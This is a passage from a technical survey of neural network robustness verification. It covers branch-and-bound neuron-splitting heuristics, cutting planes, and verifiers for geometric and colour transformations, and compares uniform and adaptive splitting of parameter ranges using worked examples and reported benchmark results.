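In the two-neuron network, the pair constraint already raises the bound on the whole box to 0.75, so the verifier finishes after one bounding call, without splitting. MN-BaB gives each such constraint its own multiplier and adjusts it together with the slopes and the split multipliers. Ferrari and colleagues report that MN-BaB raised certified accuracy by up to 28% on challenging networks. The largest gain came on networks with much higher ordinary accuracy than those earlier verifiers usually handled.

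GCP-CROWN (2022) extends bound propagation to general cutting planes. These can constrain neurons' inputs and outputs, as well as the variables that mark each neuron as active (1) or inactive (0) in a mixed-integer program. GCP-CROWN can take these constraints from a mixed-integer solver and enforce them with multipliers on a GPU.

BICCOS, from 2024, derives cutting planes from the search itself. Take the conflict from the previous section, in which no counterexample has neuron 3 active and neuron 7 inactive. As a linear constraint, it becomes

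a3 ≤ a7,

where a3 and a7 are the 0-or-1 variables of the two neurons. NeuralSAT can only draw a conclusion from the conflict once one of these neurons has a fixed state. The inequality also works in the relaxation, where the variables can take values between 0 and 1. If a3 is 0.6, for example, a7 must be at least 0.6. One proved part can therefore tighten the bounds in many others.

A part with many conditions gives a weak constraint, because it excludes only one rare combination of neuron states. BICCOS therefore tries to drop conditions that the proof didn't need. If the proof works with neuron 3 active and neuron 7 in any state, then neuron 3 must be inactive (a3 = 0) in every counterexample. α,β-CROWN now includes both kinds of cutting plane.

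### Activations other than ReLU

A ReLU consists of two linear pieces, so splitting it once leaves a linear function in each branch. Many networks also contain curved functions, such as the sigmoid, or multiply neuron values together, and these can remain nonlinear after a split. Ferrari and colleagues note that branch and bound gives a complete verifier only if the activations are piecewise linear.

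The function z² illustrates the difference. For z between −1 and 1, the upper line joining the ends of the curve has height 1, so its largest gap from the curve is 1. If the verifier cuts the range at zero, the largest gap in each half is 1/4. Cutting each half at its midpoint reduces the gap to 1/16, but no finite number of cuts removes it.

GenBaB, which Zhouxing Shi and others published in 2025, applies branch and bound to such functions. It splits a neuron by cutting its input range at a chosen point, then computes new lines for each part. The midpoint isn't always the best cutting point, because a curve may bend sharply in one region and be almost straight elsewhere. GenBaB therefore calculates good cutting points in advance and looks them up during verification. It can also split the inputs of operations such as multiplication, which ReLU-based rules don't cover.

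### Choosing the neuron

The order of splits can decide how long a proof takes. Swisa and Katz (2025) warn in *Learning to Split* that a poor choice of neurons can lead to exponentially many parts. Suppose the two-neuron network has a third input x3, also between −1 and 1, and the term 0.01·ReLU(x3) lowers its margin slightly. If the verifier splits on the neurons for p and q, the proof still takes five bounding calls. If it starts with the new neuron, the bound hardly changes in either part, so the verifier has to carry out the whole search in both, for a total of 11 calls. In a large network, a poor early choice can make the verifier repeat the same work in every later part.

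**BaBSR.** BaBSR estimates how much each split would improve the bound. Let u and l be the highest and lowest input of a neuron, b its constant, and w the amount by which the linear bound falls when the neuron's output rises by 1. Write λ = u/(u − l) for the slope of the upper line. The score is the absolute value of

min(λ·w·b, (λ − 1)·w·b) + max(0, w)·(−u·l/(u − l)).

The last factor is the gap between the ReLU and its upper line, so a neuron has a high score when its gap is large and it strongly affects the margin. In the two-neuron network, b is zero and w is 1, so both neurons have a score of 1. A neuron with the same weight and a range from −0.2 to 2.2 would have a score of only 0.18.

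BaBSR scores all neurons in one backward pass. This makes it fast, but the scores ignore how splitting one neuron affects the others. On TwinStream, where fixing one neuron strongly affects its neighbours, BaBSR was among the worst neuron-splitting methods.

**Filtered smart branching** (FSB) uses BaBSR's scores only to shortlist neurons. It then tries splitting each one, computes bounds for both parts and keeps the best candidate. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes FSB as the standard rule in α,β-CROWN.

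MN-BaB needs a different score because BaBSR and FSB ignore its multi-neuron constraints. The multipliers of these constraints show how strongly each one affects the bound, and MN-BaB scores a neuron by adding up the effects of the constraints that involve it. Ferrari and colleagues also adjust the expected improvement from each split for the computation it requires, since some splits take much longer than others.

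**Learned rules.** Strong branching tries a split on every unstable neuron and keeps the best one. It usually needs few splits, but each decision takes far too long. Lu and Kumar trained a graph neural network to imitate it. The graph has the same neurons and connections as the classifier, and the trained network scores every neuron. If a split brings too little improvement, the verifier falls back on a simpler rule. The online version also uses these failures to adjust the learned rule during the proof.

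Lu and Kumar tested the rule on a CIFAR-10 classifier, allowing an hour for each problem. The table gives the average number of splits over the problems that every method solved.

| Difficulty | Problems | Splits: BaBSR | Splits: learned rule | Splits: learned rule, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 467 | 579 | 286 | 253 |
| Medium | 773 | 1,405 | 583 | 502 |
| Hard | 426 | 2,494 | 995 | 814 |

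On the hard problems, the share of timeouts fell from 41.3% with BaBSR to 21.6% with the learned rule and 18.3% with online learning. These figures probably overstate the gain a little, because Lu and Kumar defined "hard" by BaBSR's running time, so the group includes problems on which BaBSR did unusually badly. The easy group has the opposite bias, but the learned rule still halved the number of splits there. It also cut the number of splits by about half on two larger classifiers that were not used in training.

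Swisa and Katz use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and reward. Their program first imitates Marabou's existing rules, then tries its own splits. After it finishes a part of the search, it receives a penalty equal to the number of splits it used divided by the largest number it could have needed.

They tested it on the aircraft networks and counted a timeout as one hour. On 170 safety problems, it timed out on 23, compared with 25 for BaBSR, and reduced the average time from 776 to 693 seconds. On 2,970 robustness problems with L-infinity balls, it timed out on 122, compared with 144 for the best existing rule, and was about 6% faster on average. The gains are modest, and results on networks with five inputs are weak evidence about image classifiers. Training took about two hours for each set of problems, so the method suits users who need to check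 many properties of the same network.

A verifier can also reuse splits from an earlier proof without training a model. When a network is modified slightly, for example by rounding its weights, Ugare and colleagues' method starts from the splits used to verify the old version and removes the ones that helped little. In their four-ReLU example, the new proof takes three bounding calls instead of nine. On modified MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, the method was on average 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch.

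**Lookahead.** FSB considers only the immediate effect of a split. Davis and colleagues simulate two successive splits for each candidate, and they do this only near the start of the search, where a bad choice causes the most extra work. In Marabou, they rate a split by how many other neurons become stable. If it stabilises a neurons in one part and b in the other, the score is

a·b/(a + b + 1).

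A split with five in each part scores 2.3, while a split with nine in one part and one in the other scores 0.8. The formula therefore gives higher scores to splits that make both parts easier.

With BaBSR choosing the remaining splits, lookahead raised the number of solved problems in one benchmark from 30 to 47 out of 235. However, these problems concern regions defined by neural activation patterns, not L-infinity balls around images. On 2,000 MNIST problems, the total rose only from 1,082 to 1,101. In α,β-CROWN, lookahead solved 619 of 1,072 image problems, compared with 617 for FSB. On problems that required branch and bound, lookahead was on average 15% to 24% faster, depending on the network.

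Lookahead can slow down proofs of easy problems. One proof in Marabou took 2.48 seconds with lookahead instead of 0.22, because the simulations took longer than the original search. On a hard problem, lookahead cut the time from 538 to 66 seconds.

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BMiner, a program that keeps FSB's scores but computes fewer bounds. The bound usually rises with each split along a path, going from negative to positive. Ordinary branch and bound computes it after every split, while BMiner fixes several neurons at once and checks only whether the resulting part is proved.

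One version of BMiner estimates how many splits it needs from the rate at which the bound has risen. If the bound is −8 at the start and −5 after three splits, it has gained 1 per split, so BMiner tries eight splits next. If eight splits prove the part, BMiner searches for a shorter path that also works. It must then examine the opposite state of each neuron it fixed on that path, so that the final parts still cover the whole ball.

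Ren and colleagues tested BMiner on 500 MNIST and CIFAR-10 problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Compared with α,β-CROWN, it took 17% to 29% less time on average, depending on the network, and certified 373 problems instead of 364. In the worst case it took 16.7% longer, because it overshot and had to go back. A simpler version, which tries 1, 2, 4 and then 8 splits without an estimate, was only about 4% faster on four of the five networks.

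Ren and colleagues ran their tests on an eight-core machine and mention no graphics processor. α,β-CROWN can bound many parts in parallel on a graphics processor, so skipping some of them may save less time there.

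## Where did uniform splitting become standard?

Verifiers built for ordinary image changes, such as scaling and contrast, usually split uniformly. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) note in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* that such changes can easily deceive networks. When a camera tilts or the light fades, thousands of pixels change together. The verifiers in the previous sections instead cover every image in an L-infinity ball, where each pixel can change independently of the others, though real images rarely change this way.

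### From pixel noise to feature neighbourhoods

A small movement can cause a large change in L-infinity distance. Suppose a white pixel with value 1 lies next to a black pixel with value 0, and the picture shifts sideways by a tenth of a pixel. The black pixel gets a tenth of its new value from its white neighbour and rises to 0.1, more than three times the common radius of 8/255. A shift of one whole pixel changes it by 1, and an L-infinity ball of radius 1 contains every possible image.

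Training against L-infinity noise also gives little protection against shifts of the image. In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019), Balunović, Baader and colleagues trained the same MNIST network in several ways and tried 100 random shifts of up to two pixels on each image. The shifts caused it to misclassify 52% of the images after ordinary training, 45.5% after adversarial training against L-infinity noise, and 4% after training that included shifted copies of the images.

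Some researchers therefore certify feature neighbourhoods, the sets of images reached by varying a few parameters such as rotation angle or brightness. In *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022) write a feature as a function f(x, δ) that changes image x by an amount δ. The neighbourhood contains f(x, δ) for every δ up to some limit. Rotation has one parameter, and rotation combined with scaling has two, whether the image has 784 pixel values or 3,072.

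The changes are allowed to be plainly visible, because a person can still recognise the object. But a certificate for rotations doesn't cover a rotated image with added noise unless the verifier also allows for the noise. It therefore complements, rather than replaces, a certificate for a pixel ball.

Testing a fine grid of angles does not prove robustness either. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* that a million evenly spaced angles between 0 and 90 degrees still leave gaps of 0.00009 degrees, any of which could contain an angle at which the network misclassifies the image. Enumeration can prove robustness only to changes with finitely many settings, such as shifts by whole pixels. For continuous changes such as rotation, a verifier has to bound the network's outputs over whole ranges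 of the parameter.

### Why a box around the images is too loose

The most direct approach is to find the lowest and highest value of each pixel over the whole neighbourhood and pass the resulting box to an L-infinity verifier. A strip of three pixels shows why this fails. A white dot starts on the first pixel and moves to the third. After a shift of t pixels, with t between 0 and 2, the values are

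- a = max(0, 1 − t)
- b = 1 − |1 − t|
- c = max(0, t − 1)

Let the network's margin be

ReLU(a − c) + ReLU(c − a) + b − 0.5.

The two ReLUs add up to |a − c|, which equals |1 − t|. So the margin is 0.5 at every position of the dot, and the network is robust.

Over the whole movement, however, each pixel takes every value from 0 to 1. The smallest box around these images therefore contains every three-pixel image, including an all-black one with a margin of −0.5. No shift produces that image, but an exact solver given the box would correctly report it as a counterexample. Tighter relaxations and neuron splitting can't help, because the box contains the misclassified image.

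The same happens with real pictures. The box around all copies of a "1" rotated by up to 30 degrees includes a fan-shaped smear, in which every pixel has the highest value it reaches at any angle. It also includes other images that mix pixel values from different angles. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen report that L-infinity verifiers perform very poorly on feature neighbourhoods for this reason.

Boxes become useful when a verifier splits the parameter range. If it splits the dot's movement into five equal parts and encloses each in its own box, interval bounds give a margin of at least 0.1 in every part. With four equal parts, the bound is exactly zero, which is not enough for certification.

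The DeepPoly paper used boxes in this way to certify rotations. According to Balunović and colleagues, it applied interval arithmetic to each step of the rotation and passed the resulting pixel intervals to the DeepPoly verifier. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen list this work among the methods that split uniformly.

### Linear bounds on the pixels

DeepG, the verifier of Balunović and colleagues, keeps track of how pixel values depend on the parameters. In each cell of the parameter range, it bounds every pixel above and below by linear functions of the parameters. These bounds are exact for the first half of the dot's movement, where a = 1 − t, b = t and c = 0, so the margin is (1 − t) + t − 0.5 = 0.5 throughout that half. The other half works the same way, so DeepG needs two cells instead of five.

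Under rotation, pixel values follow curves, and DeepG has to find suitable lines. To get a lower line for one pixel in one cell, it works as follows:

1. Sample some parameter values and compute the pixel's value at each.
2. Use a linear program to find the line that stays below all the samples and is closest to them on average.
3. Compute an upper limit on how far the true curve falls below this line between the samples.
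4. Lower the line by that amount.

The paper illustrates this with a rotation range of 0 to 90 degrees, cut into two equal cells. In the first cell, five sampled angles give pixel values of 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The linear program returns the line 1.07 − 0.90·φ, where φ is the angle in radians. The curve may fall below this line by 0.08, calculated with a tolerance of 0.02, so DeepG lowers the line by 0.10 to 0.97 − 0.90·φ.

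Step 3 uses a second, adaptive kind of splitting. DeepG bounds the error over a small range using the error at the centre and a limit on how fast it can change, then repeatedly splits the range with the worst bound. This search applies only to the formula for a single pixel. DeepG runs the network verifier on the larger cells of a uniform outer grid.

The table below compares DeepG and boxes on the same cells. It gives the share of correctly classified images, from a set of 100 test images, that each method certified.

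| Images and changes | Boxes | DeepG |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST, shifts up to 2 pixels in each direction | 0% | 77.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, scaling up to 20% | 19.1% | 70.8% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 2° and shearing up to 2% | 0% | 54.2% |

Both methods passed their pixel bounds to DeepPoly, so the difference comes from the description of the images and not from the network verifier.

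Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) reran DeepG in *Certified geometric robustness* and reported its cell sizes. On MNIST, DeepG certified 86 of the 98 correctly classified images (87.8%) with ten 6-degree cells, and all 98 with sixty 1-degree cells. On CIFAR-10, it certified 65 of 74 (87.8%) with twenty 1-degree cells. The matching percentages suggest that the original experiments used 6-degree cells for MNIST and 1-degree cells for CIFAR-10.

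Using smaller cells can add a lot of computing time when the network is large. For a CIFAR-10 network with 558,000 neurons and rotations of up to 2 degrees, DeepG took about 25 seconds to compute the pixel bounds, and DeepPoly then took 1,652 seconds per image to process them.

### Turning the transformation into layers

In Semantify-NN, Mohapatra and colleagues instead write the image transformation as extra layers in front of the classifier. The original image becomes part of the weights, and the new network's only inputs are the transformation's parameters. An ordinary L-infinity verifier can then work on a box with one or two dimensions.

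Brightness and contrast show how this works. If x is a pixel's original value, c the change in contrast and s the change in brightness, the new value is (1 + c)·x + s, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. Two ReLUs compute this exactly:

ReLU((1 + c)·x + s) − ReLU((1 + c)·x + s − 1).

Since x is a fixed number, the input to each ReLU is linear in c and s. Changes in hue, saturation and lightness can also be written exactly using ReLUs.

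The table gives the average change that Mohapatra and colleagues could certify for a six-layer CIFAR-10 network. The scales for saturation and lightness run from 0 to 1. The last column gives the average smallest change that fooled the network in a grid search, which is an upper limit on what anyone can certify.

| Feature | Same epsilon for all pixels | Separate interval for each pixel | Added layers | Added layers and splitting | Grid search |
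|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 0.2° | 1.7° | 21° | 58° | 87° |
| Saturation | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.101 | 0.314 | 0.342 |
| Lightness | 0.0004 | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.244 | 0.263 |

With the added layers alone, the certified change was 12 to 47 times larger than with separate pixel intervals. Splitting into a few parts then closed most of the remaining gap for saturation and lightness.

Rotation is much harder. The influence of one original pixel on one rotated pixel is zero at most angles but can rise to 1 within a narrow range, so two straight lines bound it only loosely. Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that ordinary splitting would need about 40,000 parts to give good results on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

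They therefore combine two kinds of splitting. In explicit splitting, the ordinary kind, the verifier checks each cell separately. Implicit splitting divides a cell further, but only to calculate the neurons' ranges. The verifier finds each neuron's lowest and highest input in every part, merges these into one range for the whole cell, and uses that range to build a single pair of lines. Even a cell with a hundred implicit parts needs only one pass through the linear relaxation.

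For rotations, the explicit cells were all 0.5 degrees wide, and each had 100 implicit parts.

| Network | No splitting | 10 implicit parts | 0.5° cells with 100 implicit parts | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 2 × 1,024 | 0.627° | 2.515° | 46.24° | 51.42° |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.008° | 0.042° | 10.65° | 30.81° |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 0.041° | 0.206° | 31.53° | 33.43° |

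The MNIST result required about 92 cells per image. The averages come from 200 images with randomly chosen target classes, so a proof against all wrong classes could cover smaller angles. Even so, splitting made far more difference here than for colours.

### Why one pass can never certify some ranges

Implicit splitting stops helping if the explicit cells are too wide. In a smaller test on ten MNIST images with ten implicit parts per cell, the average certified angle was 50 degrees with 0.5-degree cells, 40 with 1-degree cells, 30 with 2-degree cells, and zero with 3-degree cells.

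Mohapatra and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They prove that if one pass of a linear-relaxation verifier certifies a set of images, it also certifies every image in their convex hull, which contains all pixel-by-pixel weighted averages of the images.

To see why, take two images y and z from the set and their average:

1. The first layer's neurons receive weighted sums of the pixels, so each neuron's input for the average image lies halfway between its inputs for y and z. It therefore falls within the range that the verifier has already computed.
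2. The verifier's two lines enclose the neuron's function over that entire range, so they are also valid for the average image.
3. The same argument applies to each later layer. In the end, the verifier has a linear lower bound on the margin that is valid for y, z and their average.
4. This bound is positive at y and at z. Because it is linear, its value at the average lies halfway between these two positive numbers and must also be positive.

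Other weighted averages work the same way. This is harmless for an L-infinity ball, which is convex and so already contains every average of its points, but a set of rotated images usually doesn't. Mohapatra and colleagues show two versions of a handwritten 3 whose average looks like an 8. A perfect classifier should label both originals 3 and the average 8. A single pass therefore can't certify that it labels both originals 3, because the same bound would also prove that it labels the average 3.

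The three-pixel strip has the same problem. The dot begins at (1, 0, 0) and ends at (0, 0, 1), and the margin is 0.5 at both positions. The average of these two images is (0.5, 0, 0.5), which shows two grey dots with a gap between them and has a margin of −0.5. No choice of lines can therefore certify the whole movement in a single pass, although the network is robust throughout. Two cells were enough because the images in each half of the movement form a straight line segment, which contains all its averages.

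The argument shows that some ranges need splitting, but not that the cells must be equal or that the verifier must cut the parameter range. In the strip, a verifier with the added layers could instead split on the neuron whose input is a − c. That input changes sign at t = 1, so the split produces the same two halves.

Some ranges need no splitting. Cohen and colleagues certified 99 of 100 MNIST images against scaling by up to 2% while treating the whole range as one cell.

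### Many small cells

DeepG uses precise bounds on a modest number of cells. The Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV), by Yang and colleagues, instead uses loose bounds that are quick to calculate, so it can process thousands of cells for each image. For each cell, it computes an interval for every pixel and propagates those intervals through the network.

To rotate an image, FGV must compute how much each original pixel contributes to each new pixel. These contributions depend on the angle and the image size but not on the image's content, so FGV computes them once per cell and reuses them for every image in a batch. Typically, more than 99% of the contributions are zero, and FGV stores only the rest.

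The paper's appendix gives the number of cells and a single cell width for each parameter, which confirms that the cells are equal. The third column lists how many parts each parameter is split into, in the order the parameters are listed, and the product of these numbers is the total number of cells.

| Images | Changes | Parts per parameter | Cells | Certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
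| MNIST | Rotation 30° | 240 | 240 | 94.2% | 0.00045 |
| MNIST | Horizontal and vertical shifts of 2 pixels | 80 × 80 | 6,400 | 89.8% | 0.0090 |
| MNIST | Scaling 5%, rotation 5°, contrast 5%, brightness 0.01 | 20 × 80 × 2 × 1 | 3,200 | 92.6% | 0.0048 |
| MNIST | Shearing 2%, rotation 2°, scaling 2%, contrast 2%, brightness 0.001 | 16 × 64 × 16 × 1 × 1 | 16,384 | 96.3% | 0.024 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Rotation 5° | 10,000 | 10,000 | 13.1% | 0.285 |

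Each range covers both directions, so "rotation 30°" means rotations from −30 to 30 degrees. The certified shares are calculated over all test images. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the network classified only 26% of the unchanged images correctly.

The grids are finer in some parameters than in others. Splitting each of five parameters into only 16 parts would give more than a million cells. Yang and colleagues avoid this by leaving small changes in contrast and brightness unsplit.

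FGV was up to 42,623 times faster than DeepG on MNIST, but the two verifiers ran on different networks. Yang and colleagues trained FGV's network specifically to have good interval bounds. Cohen and colleagues found that FGV performed much worse on DeepG's own CIFAR-10 network, which had no such training. They tested rotations of up to 10 degrees in either direction.

| Verifier | Cell width | Cells | Certified | Seconds per image |
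|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGV | 0.002° | 10,000 | 6% | 0.57 |
| FGV | 0.0002° | 100,000 | 19% | 5.39 |
| FGV | 0.00002° | 1,000,000 | 23% | 44.4 |
| FGV | 0.000002° | 10,000,000 | 23% | 443 |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 20 | 65% | 1.90 |

Using ten times as many cells took ten times as long, and going beyond a million cells certified no more images. In exact arithmetic, the error of interval bounds keeps shrinking as the cells get smaller. Rounding may explain why progress stopped, since 32-bit floating-point numbers near 10 are about 0.000001 apart, which is half the width of the smallest cell. Twenty cells with good linear bounds certified almost three times as many images as ten million cells with interval bounds.

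### A more uniform method in 2026

The last row of that table is for Super-DeepG, which Cohen and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA published in April 2026. They want to verify networks that detect runways during landing, but their experiments so far have been on image classifiers.

Super-DeepG encloses each pixel between two lines, as DeepG does. Cohen and colleagues prove that the best lower line for a set of samples always touches at least one of them, because otherwise one could raise it. In DeepG's earlier example, the line 1.07 − 0.90·φ touches the first and last samples. Using this proof, Super-DeepG tries each sample in turn, calculates the best slope for a line through it, and keeps the best line. This replaces DeepG's linear program with a few simple operations that a graphics processor can do for all pixels at once.

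The other major change concerns the search for errors between the samples. DeepG repeatedly splits the part with the worst bound, so each step has to wait for the previous one. Super-DeepG cuts the cell into N equal parts and checks them all simultaneously. Suppose the cell has width w and the difference between the pixel's value and the line changes by at most L per unit of the parameter. The difference can then fall below its value at the midpoint of a part by at most

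L·w/(2N).

Keeping this below a tolerance ε requires N to be at least L·w/(2ε), which is 250 parts for w = 1 degree, L = 0.5 per degree and ε = 0.001. DeepG's adaptive search could need fewer parts, but a graphics processor can evaluate all 250 together.

Super-DeepG therefore splits uniformly at both levels. For the outer cells, Cohen and colleagues divide each range into "fixed-size intervals" and verify the network on each one with CROWN, or with CROWN combined with interval bounds.

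On MNIST, with rotations of up to 30 degrees split into 1-degree cells, DeepG and Super-DeepG both certified 98 of 100 images. DeepG took 211 seconds per image and Super-DeepG took 0.40 seconds. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the new algorithm, because DeepG ran on a CPU and Super-DeepG ran on a GPU.

The outer cells still mattered more than the inner ones. Reducing the cell width from 6 degrees to 1 raised the number of certified images from 86 to 98, while increasing N from 250 to 25,000 helped only slightly. With 6-degree cells, a method that uses piecewise linear bounds certified 91 images, so a tighter description of the images can partly replace smaller cells.

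Super-DeepG also certified images under rotation for a Tiny ImageNet network from the 2024 verifier competition, though the network had no special training for rotations. For rotations of up to 5 degrees in either direction, it split the range into 500 cells of 0.02 degrees and certified 18 of 100 images in 3.7 seconds each. FGV certified 10 before smaller cells made it run out of memory.

### Why equal cells suit these problems

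Uniform splitting is practical here because the number of cells depends on the number of transformation parameters, not the number of pixels. A rotation range of 20 degrees requires 20 one-degree cells for both MNIST and CIFAR-10, even though a CIFAR-10 image has almost four times as many values.

The verifier usually has to split the range of angles because the rotated images form a curved set, which a single pass may be unable to certify. Equal cells are a reasonable starting point because a 1-degree rotation moves a given pixel the same distance from any starting angle. In a 28-by-28 MNIST image, the corner pixels move about a third of a pixel per degree, or about two pixels across a 6-degree cell. Pixel values can then rise and fall several times within the cell, so straight lines fit them poorly. One-degree cells avoid most of this problem over the whole range.

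This argument is based only on how the image changes. The network's margin may be much lower at one end of the range, where smaller cells would be more useful. DeepG's developers looked for a better rule for placing the cuts, but in 2019 they had not found one that noticeably improved on equal parts.

A fixed grid also suits parallel hardware, and it saves FGV work because all images share the same cells and therefore the same rotation calculations. If each image had its own cuts, the program would have to repeat much of that work for every image.

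These advantages depend on fast calls to the network verifier. Yang and colleagues identify the pixel bounds as the main bottleneck of earlier geometric verifiers, but Balunović and colleagues report that these bounds take only a small part of DeepG's total time. Which step takes longest probably depends on the network and the hardware. On DeepG's largest network, the verifier calls took most of the time, so doubling the number of cells would nearly double the total time unless smaller cells made each call faster.

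### How the claim spread to L-infinity verifiers

Uniform splitting is therefore common among verifiers of feature neighbourhoods. Cohen and colleagues write that "all approaches" to geometric verification have a setting for dividing the parameter range, and they used equal cells for every verifier they ran. The claim that L-infinity verifiers commonly split uniformly seems to go back to a sentence in the 2022 paper by Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen:

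"All works also employ uniform splitting."

The sentence about uniform splitting ends a paragraph on related work. The paragraph first cites eleven papers on verifiers for L-infinity balls, then four on feature verification. Just before the sentence, it describes how the earlier feature verifiers used boxes, how DeepG computes linear bounds and how Semantify-NN adds layers. In this context, "all works" means the feature verifiers, although read alone it could include the L-infinity verifiers.

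The paper's next paragraph supports this reading. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen write there that many verifiers rely on either uniform splitting or branch and bound. They cite only Semantify-NN, DeepG and DeepPoly for uniform splitting, and seven papers for branch and bound, including those on BaBSR and beta-CROWN. If "all works" included the L-infinity verifiers, it would contradict these citations, because beta-CROWN also appears among the L-infinity verifiers.

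Even for feature verifiers, saying that "all" use uniform splitting may be slightly too strong. The fourth paper cited on feature verification, by Shiqi Wang and others in 2018, is not listed among the uniform splitters.

The two groups are easy to confuse because DeepPoly is an L-infinity verifier, but Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen cite it both as one and for uniform splitting, which in their account belongs to the verification of features such as rotation. In many feature verifiers, an outer program splits the parameter range and calls an L-infinity verifier on each part. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's own verifier, VeeP, calls a GPU version of DeepPoly, but it chooses the size of each part from earlier results instead of using equal parts.

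An example in the paper's appendix blurs the distinction further by using an L-infinity ball with two inputs, for simplicity, to illustrate splitting a feature neighbourhood. The example splits this square into two smaller squares along its diagonal, but covering the whole square would take four. Two parts are enough for a feature with one parameter, where the images lie along a single path.

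## Do adaptive splits beat a uniform grid?

A network's margin usually varies over a range of angles or brightness levels, so some parts of the range need smaller cells than others. In a uniform grid, every cell has to be small enough for the hardest part. Adaptive methods choose the cells during the run, based on the verifier's results so far.

### Two ways to waste calls

The simplest adaptive method is bisection. The program runs the verifier on the whole range, halves the range if the verifier cannot certify it, and repeats on each half. Bisection is the branch and bound from the earlier sections, applied to the parameters of an image change.

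Suppose we want to certify rotations from 0 to 16 degrees. Up to 12 degrees, the verifier can certify any cell that is at most 4 degrees wide. Beyond 12 degrees, it can certify only cells that are at most half a degree wide. Someone who knew this in advance would need 11 verifier calls, three for 4-degree cells and eight for half-degree cells.

A uniform grid needs 32 half-degree cells, 24 of which cover the easy part, where three larger cells would do. Bisection ends with the ideal 11 cells, but it makes 21 calls because it first fails on ten larger cells.

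If the whole range is equally hard, the grid needs fewer calls. When every part needs half-degree cells, the grid still makes 32 calls and bisection makes 63. Bisection does worst when the largest workable width is just below one of the widths that halving produces. If the verifier can certify any cell up to 0.9 degrees wide, a grid needs only 18 calls. Bisection fails at 1 degree, halves the cells to half a degree, and again makes 63 calls.

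These counts assume that the right cell size for the grid is known in advance. Bisection finds it as it runs, and for one parameter it needs at most about four times as many calls as the best grid.

Adding a second parameter makes the grid much more wasteful if the hard region is small. If both parameters run from 0 to 16 and only one 4-by-4 corner needs half-unit cells, the grid has 1,024 cells, while bisection makes 157 calls.

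### Which range should a program halve?

With several inputs, a bisecting program must also choose which range to halve. The two-neuron network from the earlier sections shows how four rules for choosing differ. Its margin is 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The true minimum is 0.5, but linear bounds on the whole box fail to prove that the margin is positive. Halving x1 gives lower bounds of −1/6 and 7/6, so only the first half needs more work. Halving x2 gives −1/6 in both halves, so x1 is the better choice.

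| Rule | Score for x1 | Score for x2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the range (longest edge) | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| Largest gradient times width (ReluVal) | 4 | 2 | x1 |
| Lower of the two estimated bounds (BaBSB) | −1/6 | −1/6 | Tie |
| Size of the input's term in a zonotope | 1 | 0 | x1 |

The **longest-edge** rule halves the widest input range and needs no information about the network, but its choice depends on the units. In the toy aircraft network from the section on uniform splitting, the distance ranges from 4 to 6 and the angle from 1 to 5, so the rule correctly halves the angle. With distance units a hundred times smaller, the distance would range from 400 to 600 and the rule would halve it instead. Rescaling the inputs to comparable ranges reduces this problem.

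**ReluVal** measures each input's influence using the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that input. It bounds the gradient over the whole box and multiplies that bound by the width of the input's range. In the aircraft example the output is x + 2y, so the distance x scores 1 × 2 = 2 and the angle y scores 2 × 4 = 8. Changing an input's units doesn't affect its score, because units that make the range a hundred times wider also make the gradient a hundred times smaller.

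**BaBSB**, the input splitter of Bunel and colleagues, estimates the result of each possible cut before making one. For every input, it computes a quick lower bound on the margin in each half and records the lower of the two. It then cuts the input with the highest recorded bound. Because the rule ignores the higher bound in each pair, the table shows a tie even though halving x1 would settle one half completely. Bunel and colleagues mention the higher bound or the product of the two as alternatives.

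In their aircraft experiments, BaBSB differs from BaB, their longest-edge program, only in the splitting rule, and they attribute a significant part of BaBSB's advantage to that rule. The extra estimates didn't slow the search. On a subset of 20 properties, BaBSB averaged 1.81 seconds per part, compared with 2.11 for BaB.

ReCIPH is one of the rules that PyRAT uses on smaller problems (*The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, 2024). It chooses which input to split based on both the width of the input's range and its relation to the output (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, 2024). A zonotope already contains such a relation. For the two-neuron network, it expresses the output as 1.5 − e1 − 0.5·e3 − 0.5·e4, where e1 stands for x1 and the term for x2 has cancelled. An input whose term has cancelled can still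 be worth splitting. Halving the range of x2 would raise the bound from −0.5 to −1/6, because it narrows the ranges of both neurons.

Lemesle and colleagues also note that this approach becomes less effective as the number of inputs grows, as input splitting does in general.

A program can also improve by making each verifier call faster, without changing where it splits. Most verifiers repeat some preparatory work on every call, although the network stays the same throughout the search. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents Scepter, which generates code for one network and reuses it for every cell. The experiments include a neural network that controls a quadrotor drone. With the same splitting procedure and type of bound, Scepter proved properties that a standard bounding library left unresolved.

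### Predicting the next cell

Even with a better choice of input, bisection still makes failed calls on cells that are too large. VeeP (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen) tries to avoid them by predicting how large a cell GPUPoly, the GPU version of DeepPoly, can verify. It starts at the original image and works outwards. At each step it chooses a width, calls GPUPoly on the next cell, and moves forward if the call succeeds.

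Larger cells can take GPUPoly much longer to certify, so the largest cell it can certify isn't always the best choice. VeeP therefore predicts two quantities for a cell of width w.

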